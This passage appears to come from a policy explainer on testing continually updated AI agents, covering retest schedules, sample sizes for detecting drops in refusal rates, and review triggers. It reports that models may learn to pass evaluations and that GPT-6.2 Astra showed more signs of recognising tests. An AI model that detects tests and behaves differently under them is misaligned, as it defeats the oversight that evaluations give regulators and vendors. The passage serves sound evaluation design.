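Because individually harmless notes can add up to a less safe agent, the vendor should also repeat the full tests after a set number of changes, however minor each one looks. The tests need to be fairly large. By the formula used for the comparison with a frozen copy, detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 95% takes about 280 harmful requests for each version, and detecting a fall to 98% takes about 2,300. At the usual 5% significance level, weekly tests of an agent that never changed would still give two or three false alarms a year.

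The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model under constant evaluation may learn to pass evaluations. A vendor can prevent the agent from learning directly from a test by testing a copy and then discarding it, so that nothing from the test enters the agent's memory or training data. That won't help if the model recognises tests anyway, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra. Checks on a random sample of real decisions are harder for an agent to recognise as tests.

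Fixed triggers still make sense where a mistake spreads quickly or can't be undone. Two plausible triggers are letting lessons from one customer reach others and letting an agent make payments without review. A person or company makes each of these decisions on a known date, so a regulator could check whether the tests came first. It would be much harder to establish when an agent started improving through its own work.
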